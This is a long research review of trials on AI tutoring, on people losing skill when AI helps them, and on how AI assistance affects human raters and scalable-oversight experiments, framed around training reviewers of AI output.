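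Pupils who retried the same question got it right 93.0% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. The first question of the next unit is a better test of learning, because it was a new problem that pupils answered without help. They got it right 66.2% of the time after LearnLM, 60.7% after a human tutor and 56.2% after a hint.

LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have had no advantage. Because a human checked every LearnLM message, the trial compared a human and an AI working together with a human working alone. Each unit also built on the one before it, so success on the next question is weak evidence of transfer or lasting memory.

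A larger trial addresses some of these weaknesses. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it began with 1,525 pupils at ten schools and was to run for 12 weeks. The registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), describes four groups. One gets the usual hints, one gets human tutors, and two get a supervised AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also has access to the pupil's past performance and mistakes. The main outcome is an independent standardised test. The intervention was due to end in June 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

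*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors without a human supervisor. Its 2,383 students, most of them aged 18 to 23, took a test with questions modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. They then spent an hour with a human tutor, one of 13 AI tutors, or videos on unrelated subjects, and took a second test unaided. Compared with the videos, AI tutoring raised scores by 6.15 percentage points, or about one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than those with human tutors, which the researchers judged small enough to call the two equivalent.

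That equivalence held for the math questions and both sections combined, but the researchers could not establish it for the verbal section alone. It also probably depends on a small number of human tutors, because the statistical test had fewer than two degrees of freedom after adjusting for sessions that shared a tutor. The AI's cost advantage is much clearer. One model that matched the human tutors cost about seven cents for the whole session.

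Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that AI tutoring was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition.

### Trials in ordinary courses

Students use a tutor differently when they have it for months and nobody is watching. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes in applied science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, with technical help from the researchers. The tools included coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice and simulated business meetings. Most instructors made students attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start immediately or wait a term.

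The researchers then compared how exam scores had changed from earlier years in the two groups of classes. Students took the exams without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). The interval is wide because they randomised classes, not individual students, and the analysis of exam scores covered only 44 class-terms from the experiment itself.

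Two trials in schools also found gains. Contractor and Reyes describe a trial in Sierra Leone where mathematics classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons for eight weeks. Pupils in those classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on an unassisted test than pupils who had standard teaching. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of about a third of a standard deviation from Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, the exams English pupils take at 16. That result is more tentative because many pupils dropped out and the follow-up was short.

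The University of Maryland got the opposite result when it tested its own tutor. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that the university's provost asked for the study before offering the tool to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomly assigned the tutor to the classes of 15 of 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The classes had 2,379 students in all. Among sections of the same course, students with the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than students without it. Their recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments was 0.90 standard deviations lower.

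Liu and colleagues also found that about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. Only 11% were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on the student's own work. This suggests that many students used the tutor as an assistant, although it doesn't prove that doing so lowered their grades.

The loss of 0.37 standard deviations is uncertain despite the number of students, because there were only 30 instructors and one or two unusually strict graders could shift the result. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. The trial also measured final grades rather than performance on an unassisted test. If quizzes and assignments count towards the grade, students who skip them lose marks even if they know the material just as well. The trial is good evidence that a tutor can displace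 other coursework, but weaker evidence that students who used one became less able.

Li and colleagues attribute the success of their tools to instructors, who know their own students and can design for them. That may be part of the explanation, but Maryland's instructors also chose the course materials that the tutor drew on and could set it to tutor or to instruct directly. The two trials also used different measures, supervised exams in one and grades in the other. Neither trial shows which feature of a tutor matters, because neither varied one feature at a time.

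### Do guardrails always help?

Many developers add guardrails to their tutors, such as telling them not to give away answers. Others restrict when students can use the tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using the same AI tool more actively. In four of them, the steered learners did better on later tests. One of the four was the Turkish high-school trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a tutoring prompt largely removed the harm that an ordinary chatbot did.

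In the other two studies, the steering made no clear difference. Programming students in Munich worked on an exercise with a tutor designed to guide them, with unrestricted ChatGPT or with no AI, and all three groups learned about the same amount. In Nottingham, students learning Esperanto with ChatGPT got written advice on using it to learn, and did no better on the exam than students without the advice.

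In one trial, unrestricted access to an AI tutor produced a larger gain than delayed access. Contractor and Reyes report that Fischer and colleagues asked 334 university students in Berlin to study two excerpts from an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some could use it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and some had only the textbook. On an unassisted exam, students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the textbook. Students who had to wait scored 0.13 standard deviations higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

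The Berlin result is evidence against the rule that making people struggle alone first is always better. It doesn't show that tutors should give out answers, because the restriction concerned when students could use the tutor. A guardrail can stop learners from copying, but it can also deprive them of an explanation they would have used well. Whether it helps on balance depends on what learners would have done without it.

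In 2027 the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, will compare pupils who revise science with guided AI, standard AI or no AI. The pupils will take an unaided test one to two weeks later, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies*.

### What produces the gains

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why tutoring works. A tutor can make learners recall an answer from memory (retrieval practice), which tends to help them remember it better than rereading does. It can also tell them immediately whether they were right and match its hints to their mistakes. Or it may just get them to study longer. An experiment that compares tutoring with no study at all changes all of these factors at once. In *StudentBench*, for example, students with an AI tutor spent an hour on GRE questions while the comparison group watched unrelated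 videos, so some of the gain could have come from the extra hour of practice.

In their own experiment, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it, and allowed some of them to use AI. Students with AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken immediately afterward without it. A week later the difference was 0.21, which was only marginally significant. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, so longer study cannot explain the gain. However, the students had ordinary chatbots and used them in very different ways.

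*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of help after a mistake. The researchers randomised more than 6,000 pupils in Tennessee. All of them used the same mathematics platform, with the same videos, practice questions, immediate feedback and worked solutions, but only some had an AI tutor beside the exercise. A random half of the pupils also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, a requirement the researchers call a mastery rule.

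Pupils with the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right after a mistake. They also spent longer on each question and attempted fewer questions. On a test a week later, pupils who had both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised than pupils who had only the rule. The difference was marginally significant, and there was no difference on the corresponding exercise from a topic they had not practised. Both groups already had immediate feedback, so the tutor's hints and guidance after mistakes seem to add some benefit beyond that feedback, but not much after a single class period.

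Pupils under the mastery rule practiced more but did not clearly learn more. In the first exercise, they attempted 4.6 more questions and were 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row right. A week later, the rule by itself had made no clear difference to their scores. An overseer who gets ten practice items in a row right at the end of a lesson may likewise have learned less than that result suggests.

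In a trial by Chung and colleagues, high-school students learning to program in Python all had the same AI tutor. The system adapted the order and difficulty of the practice problems to some students' progress and gave the other students problems in a fixed order. Adak and colleagues report that after five months, the students with adapted problems did better on a final exam they took without assistance. The difference must have come from the choice of problems, because the tutor was the same.

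In the LearnLM trial, the written hints already addressed the pupil's particular mistake, so the benefit of a chat came from something else, perhaps from having to answer questions or just from spending longer on the problem. Eedi suggests that LearnLM did better than the human tutors because it asked pupils to find their own errors, while the humans tended to diagnose and fix them quickly. This fits with a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI that suggests replies to human tutors. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that tutors with these suggestions asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and that their pupils mastered more topics. But neither trial varied the questioning by itself.

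*AI Cosmos* (2026), from a team at Tsinghua University, tested different lesson designs using the same underlying model. Its tutoring system puts learners in a scenario with several AI characters and, for programming, a place to write and run code. In two randomised studies, learners using the system gained more in legal reasoning than those with a conventional chatbot, and mastered more unseen programming problems than those with an AI acting as a teacher. A better model cannot explain these differences, but the scenarios changed too many things at once to identify which of them helped. Like the LearnLM team, the Tsinghua team was testing its own product.

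None of these experiments isolated the effect of retrieval practice. To do that, researchers could give two groups the same tutor, problems and amount of time, and have only one group recall the relevant rule before seeing it.

### From students to paid evaluators

An AI tutor for overseers would teach working adults to find errors in somebody else's work. The closest result is for a different skill, empathic communication. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised this skill while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. This is encouraging because communicating well has no single right answer that people could just copy. But the trial measured how well people communicated, and someone who writes good replies may still be poor at spotting bad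 ones.

Exams also measure a different skill from oversight. On a mathematics exam, the student has to produce an answer, while an overseer receives work that looks finished and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it. The exam scores and grades in these trials also don't separate sensitivity from leniency.

Paid evaluators also differ from students in their reasons to learn. A student who copies a tutor's answers may do badly in the exam, but an evaluator paid by the item loses money by working through a lesson and may never face an unassisted test. In the LearnLM trial, supervising tutors most often changed the AI's messages because its persistent questions were exasperating the pupils. A code reviewer with forty changes waiting would probably lose patience sooner. An employer could pay for lesson time and make an unassisted test part of the job, which would give reviewers a reason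 to learn from the tutor instead of only taking its verdicts.

The tutors in these trials also had an easier subject. Eedi gave LearnLM the full question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so somebody had already solved the problem and diagnosed the error. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* had to write their own practice problems and answer keys, and students disputed about 11% of the mathematical answers from one model. Northcutt and colleagues did not check who was right. A wrong answer key would matter more for overseers, because they might then approve real work containing the same mistake.

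The 17 human tutors who supervised LearnLM in its trial were paid adults checking an AI's output. They sent 76.4% of its 3,617 drafts to pupils after changing at most a character or two. Three of the five tutors interviewed said they had learned from the drafts. One of them used to identify a pupil's misconception herself, and noticed that LearnLM instead asked pupils why they had chosen their answer. Another was disappointed when she got a session without the AI's suggestions.

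These tutors may have become better teachers by watching a good one. They may also have come to judge the AI's drafts by standards they picked up from the AI. The trial can't distinguish these effects because nobody tested the tutors on drafts with known faults before and after the trial. The researchers reported only five factual errors, but they got that count by asking the tutors to review the messages they had edited or rewritten, which would have missed any errors in messages the tutors approved without changes.

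## When does AI help leave people less able?

The tutor who was disappointed to work without LearnLM's suggestions may have missed only the convenience, or she may have become worse at tutoring alone than she would have been without the trial. Researchers can test for this by giving some people AI help, taking it away, and comparing how well they do without it to people who never had it. Some of these experiments found a loss of skill, and others found no loss or even a gain.

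A lower score on the unassisted test can mean that people lost a skill, or that they failed to gain one that the comparison group picked up by practising alone. Failing to learn is the main risk for new code reviewers, while experienced reviewers can lose skills they already have.

### Answers and hints in high-school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints but not answers, and some without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without AI. Pupils with the hint version solved 127% more practice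 problems and did about as well on the test as pupils who had practised without AI.

The two chatbots used the same underlying model, so the loss came from the kind of help, not from AI as such. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that pupils used the plain chatbot as a "crutch". The hint version prevented the harm but didn't raise test scores, even though its pupils did more than twice as well in practice as pupils without AI. A teacher who judged the three groups by their practice scores would have put the pupils without AI last, although neither AI group did better than them on the test.

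### Taking the AI away without warning

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested Maryland's tutor, looked for a similar effect in adults. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments, each lasting about a quarter of an hour. Some participants worked through problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while the others worked alone. The researchers had already given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

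| Experiment | Participants analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could meet that minimum by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 people with it. The AI group therefore kept more people who were already bad at fractions.

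In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared and used those scores to decide whom to exclude. This time they removed similar shares of both groups. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not statistically significant.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. This resembles the Turkish result, but here the participants chose how to use the AI.

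The remaining 12% said they had not used the AI at all. They solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the comparison group, which also worked without AI. People who ignore an available AI may be better at fractions, or more willing to work at them. The gap between the answer-takers and the comparison group was also 12 points, so differences between people could account for much of it. The subgroups had similar scores on the three opening problems, but those needed only one step each and the final problems needed three, so the opening scores may have missed differences in skill.

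Participants earned the same whatever they answered, so they had less reason to keep trying than a code reviewer who is accountable for a release. They also took the test within moments of losing the AI, and Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or builds up with regular use.

### Developers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a case closer to code review. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of the developers had a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

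On a 27-point scale, the developers who had used AI scored 4.15 points (0.74 standard deviations) lower than those who had not, and they were not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the study, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether developers could find and diagnose errors, the part of the quiz closest to an overseer's work. Developers without AI had more practice at this because they ran into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone. The gap was smallest on questions about what a piece of code does, which an overseer also needs to know. Shen and Tamkin did not plan this comparison between question types, and each group had 26 people, so it is less certain than the overall result.

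They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the developers who had AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern of use | Developers | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
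| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |

These groups are tiny (the 86% is the average of two people's scores), and the developers chose how to use the AI. The lowest scores are still worrying for oversight because the four developers who got them kept asking the AI whether their code was right, much as a reviewer might ask an assistant whether a change is safe. The seven who asked only about concepts did about as well as the developers without AI.

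Shen and Tamkin also had trouble keeping people from using AI when they weren't supposed to. In their first pilot study, 35% of the people in the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. An employer who tests overseers remotely would need similar precautions, because otherwise the people most dependent on AI could get the best scores.

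### Clinics, homework and programming contests

Short experiments can't show what happens to people who use AI at work for months. Observational studies cover longer periods, but it is harder to tell whether AI caused the changes they find.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. After that, the clinics did colonoscopies with or without the detector depending on the date. The researchers compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. The share in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

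The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they had no comparison clinics that never introduced AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The clinics did nearly twice as many of these colonoscopies in the second period as in the first.

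The results with AI also make the drop harder to interpret. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, still below their earlier rate without it. Since randomised trials generally find that AI raises detection, different patients or busier clinics may have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that endoscopists in those trials may already have become worse without AI, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. The detection rate also counts only hits, so it can't show whether the endoscopists became less sensitive or more lenient.

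*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used 3.2 million records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require students to work with a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative fall was 31% for high-school students, and there was none for ten-year-olds.

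The researchers then looked at college placement tests. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A drop that size would take a student from 70% right to about 64%. On unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI. Anyone who looked only at the unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were getting better at word problems.

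This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using it. The study times and the test results come from different groups of students. The 25% estimate is based on 6,698 answers and has a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

Competitive programmers can practise with AI for years and then enter contests that ban it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao could not see who used AI and looked for traces it might leave, such as more problems solved at the first attempt and fewer quick corrections after a failure. Among users who had not reached the finals of either of two major contests that ban AI, those whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating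 points, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached those finals, there was no clear relationship.

Among recent entrants who reached the finals of the college contest, those who shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to have slightly higher team scores. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI instead of practising and leave those who use it to support their practice. The evidence for this is fragile, because the difference between finalists and other users could shrink almost to zero once Yao allows for people who stopped practising, and because the ratings come from unsupervised contests where people could have used AI.

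### When people keep or improve their skills

A randomised trial found a gain when David Autor and colleagues gave AI to some of 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, participants drafted parts of patents and critiqued existing drafts, and raters scored the results without knowing who had used AI. Critiquing a draft is close to what an overseer does.

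At the end of the trial, the lawyers who had been given AI worked without it. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) reports that they still did 0.32 standard deviations better than the comparison group. The gain came from senior lawyers, who were 0.45 standard deviations ahead. According to Yao's summary, junior lawyers showed no average gain, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Some seem to have learned from the AI while others let it do the work.

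Yao also cites a call-centre study in which workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they first used it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* discusses a trial in which law students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, when they no longer had it.

People may need some expertise before they can learn from AI's work. Senior lawyers can see why a passage in an AI's draft is good, whereas juniors may see only that it is finished. However, the Polish endoscopists averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and they apparently got worse. The lawyers' trial is much stronger evidence because it was randomised. But drafting a patent is also very different from watching a screen for something that is usually not there, and code review has elements of both.

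### Lost practice, persistence and misjudged ability

AI may leave people less able by doing work they would have learned from. This is the simplest explanation for the debugging gap, since developers who never encountered an error had no chance to learn how to fix it. It also fits the mathematics pupils who copied answers, but it fits the endoscopists less well. Specialists with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months, especially if they still do some colonoscopies without AI.

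People may also try less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without AI feels more laborious. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off.

Giving up explains only part of the loss in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. In the first, the share of final problems solved was 17 percentage points lower among people who had used AI, and the share skipped was 9 points higher. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap. The proportion is similar in the other two experiments. The rest of the gap is wrong answers, which could come from less practice or less care.

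A third explanation is that people misjudge what they can do. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who had AI in the trial by Bastani and colleagues overestimated how much they had learned. A student who believes they have mastered a topic has no reason to keep studying it. But the developers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment correctly said that they had learned less than the others.

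Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

- **Practice:** Let people who had AI solve as many problems alone as the comparison group did. If they catch up, they had lacked practice.
- **Persistence:** Pay people for correct answers, or test them after a night's rest. If the gap closes, the problem was effort. If they also give up sooner on unrelated tasks that the AI never helped with, lack of practice can't be the reason.
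- **Misjudged ability:** Ask people to predict their scores, then give some of them a short unassisted test and tell them the result. If those people study more and do better, misjudgment was part of the problem.

The right response for an employer depends on why reviewers miss flaws. More unaided practice would help reviewers who never learned to find them, but would do little for those who know how and no longer bother. The second group might need shorter sessions, or a reason to believe that somebody will notice what they miss.

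### What if the AI is always there?

Even if reviewers will always have an AI assistant, they still need unassisted skill for when the assistant is wrong. Good results from the reviewer and assistant together can hide the loss of that skill.

Suppose an assistant flags 90 of 100 flawed pieces of code, and the reviewer can find six of the ten it misses. Together they catch 96. If relying on the assistant halves the reviewer's ability to find what it misses, they catch 93. The total has barely changed, but seven flawed pieces now get through instead of four. An employer who only tests reviewers together with their assistant could easily overlook the decline.

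Yao cites a study of an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded the accountants' expertise in tasks for which they were still accountable. They had access to the software throughout.

Lower persistence would be a problem even for reviewers who keep all their knowledge. If a reviewer has a vague doubt about an assistant's claim that a piece of code is safe, checking it means reading through the code alone, possibly for an hour, with a plausible answer already on the screen. People used to instant answers may be less willing to do that.

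Losing some skills matters little when AI is available. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz to avoid penalising syntax mistakes, which a developer can easily correct with an AI or a web search. An overseer who forgets such details loses little. It also doesn't matter if reviewers lose the ability to find flaws that the assistant always catches, as long as it really does catch them every time. Employers should therefore pay most attention to how reviewers do on the cases their assistant gets wrong.

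## What happens when AI helps people who rate AI output?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) gave raters an AI fact-checker and varied how much of its work they could see. They also measured how raters did on the cases the assistant got wrong. Some versions helped, while others made raters worse at catching mistakes. Most studies of rater assistance, including this one, test people while they have AI help, so they show little about what the raters could do alone.

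### A fact-checker with parts of its work hidden

The raters had to decide whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the answer key. The raters were online workers who lacked that training but could search the web.

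The AI fact-checker broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and treated the agreement between runs as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while 475 people working alone averaged 75.1%.

People did better than the AI where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and unaided raters 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave 89.3% accuracy overall. (The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, which may flatter the result.)

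The main experiment compared ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences, using ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked alone, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw two complete outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. The table shows how most of the groups did on the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help.

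| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) |
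| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% accuracy on sentences the AI got wrong is an estimate, calculated from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8% and its 86% accuracy on sentences the AI got right. These raters over-relied on the AI. Its finished argument helped them a great deal when it was right, but they did worse than chance when it was wrong. People working alone got 67.3% overall, so anyone who looked only at the totals would have thought this display mildly useful.

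Quotations without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The AI may often have found relevant passages but drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and raters who never saw that conclusion could draw their own. In the invoice example, such an assistant would show the reviewer the line that fetches the file and the database query behind it, and let them reach the verdict.

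This was the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%, but the evidence for it is only moderate. The study compared nine displays with one unaided group. Even if none of the displays had any effect, at least one could show a difference this strong (p = 0.023) up to about a fifth of the time. A follow-up with 264 people got a similar result, 75.1%, but people who had already done the task could take part.

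The two opposing cases contained twice as much text as any other display, so many raters may simply have ignored them.

Extra pay did not stop people from relying too much on the AI. In a separate test, raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly rate for getting at least 80% of their answers right. Those who saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong. This counts against the idea that people defer to an AI only because they have nothing at stake.

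### Raters who improved between experiments

In a third wave of experiments, people working alone got 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences right, compared with 75.1% in the first wave. They got 74.1% of the 280 uncertain sentences right, up from 67.3% in the second wave. Quotations no longer made a clear difference. The fullest display, with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered accuracy on the uncertain sentences to 70.0%.

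Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. They recruited from the same pool of workers, many of whom had by then done this task or similar ones for other teams. If they are right, people became better overseers without any teaching, and they describe no feedback on individual answers either. But no group of newcomers took the test at the same time, so other explanations remain:

- **Selection:** The third wave was open to the whole pool. If the weaker or less interested raters had drifted away, the average would have risen without anyone improving.
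- **Repeated sentences:** The third wave reused the sentences from the first, and the paper's appendix describes no rule against giving a rater the same sentence twice. This probably explains little. Typical raters who took part in every earlier round would have seen about 100 of the 1,918 sentences, or one in twenty.
- **Time:** Raters judged 25.2 sentences an hour in the first wave, when everybody worked alone. They judged 13.0 an hour in the third, when three groups out of four also had the AI's output to read. If the unaided raters slowed down too, they may have been more careful without being more skilled.
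- **Leniency:** The researchers report only accuracy, which mixes skill with leniency.

Majority verdicts improved less than individual ones, from 84.7% in the first wave to 85.8% in the third, according to the appendix. This suggests that raters made fewer individual mistakes but did not learn to catch many errors that most of them had been missing. The comparison is rough, because the third wave had fewer ratings per sentence and the main text gives 80.6% for the first wave.

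Even if the raters did learn, they may have learned from the AI, since some had used it in the second wave. In that wave, the researchers split their pool into ten groups, each with its own display. Comparing how those groups later performed without help would have tested whether any display taught people something, but the paper does not report that comparison.

A simpler explanation for the harm from the fullest display is that the AI was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so a rater who could get 74.1% alone had more to lose by following it than one who could get 67.3%. An employer that trains its reviewers therefore needs to test the AI assistant again afterwards. Jain and colleagues suggest that future assistants could aim to teach raters and improve their work over time.

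### Sandwiching

The DeepMind researchers could score their raters because trained fact-checkers had already judged every sentence. Sandwiching is a general research design that also uses expert judgments to score non-experts. Researchers choose a task where a model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from the experts, who then mark the results. Everyone may be in the participants' position with more advanced AI, except that here the experts can still tell them where they went wrong. The same design would suit a study of an AI tutor, with the experts setting and marking the unassisted test.

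Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version of this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to spend on.

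| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

These results come from only eight people, four for each task. The researchers excluded the top scorer on each task (84% and 89% without the model) because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model.

The participants answered 100 questions with the model and then another 100 without it. No comparison group worked without AI from the start, so the unassisted scores can't show whether the model had taught the participants anything. It probably hadn't taught them much, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first half of the questions and the second, even though they saw the correct answer after every question. The questions covered so many subjects that one answer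 rarely helped with the next.

They did learn how to handle this particular model. They wrote in their notes that it was good on facts and bad at arithmetic, and that clearing the conversation and asking the same thing again helped. Reviewers who learn such habits may have to unlearn them when they start using the next model.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people in this experiment often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. In their reanalysis, participants who got an exam question right had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Those who sent none did best. This fits the suspicion, but hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations, in which case we couldn't infer anything about strategy from the length.

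The story questions showed no such pattern. Nobody could have known those answers beforehand, so participants must have gained something else from the model. According to their notes, they asked it for quotations and checked them against the text, which is close to what helped the raters in the DeepMind study.

### More research, more confidence in wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on topics where participants would know little that the model didn't: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%.

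In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat. People who only chatted got 69% right, significantly less than the model alone. Those who had read the arguments got 73%, but the researchers found no significant overall benefit from reading them.

The arguments did raise accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Even with that gain, the two groups together got only 72 of 192 such questions right, fewer than they would have got by guessing.

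In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had given the correct answer during the chat. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. If the model made its mistakes consistently, people would have far fewer contradictions to notice.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. Half of them also got a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list got 73% right, and those without it got 74%. The lists may not have helped because they were poor. For the questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly, subject experts judged that only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

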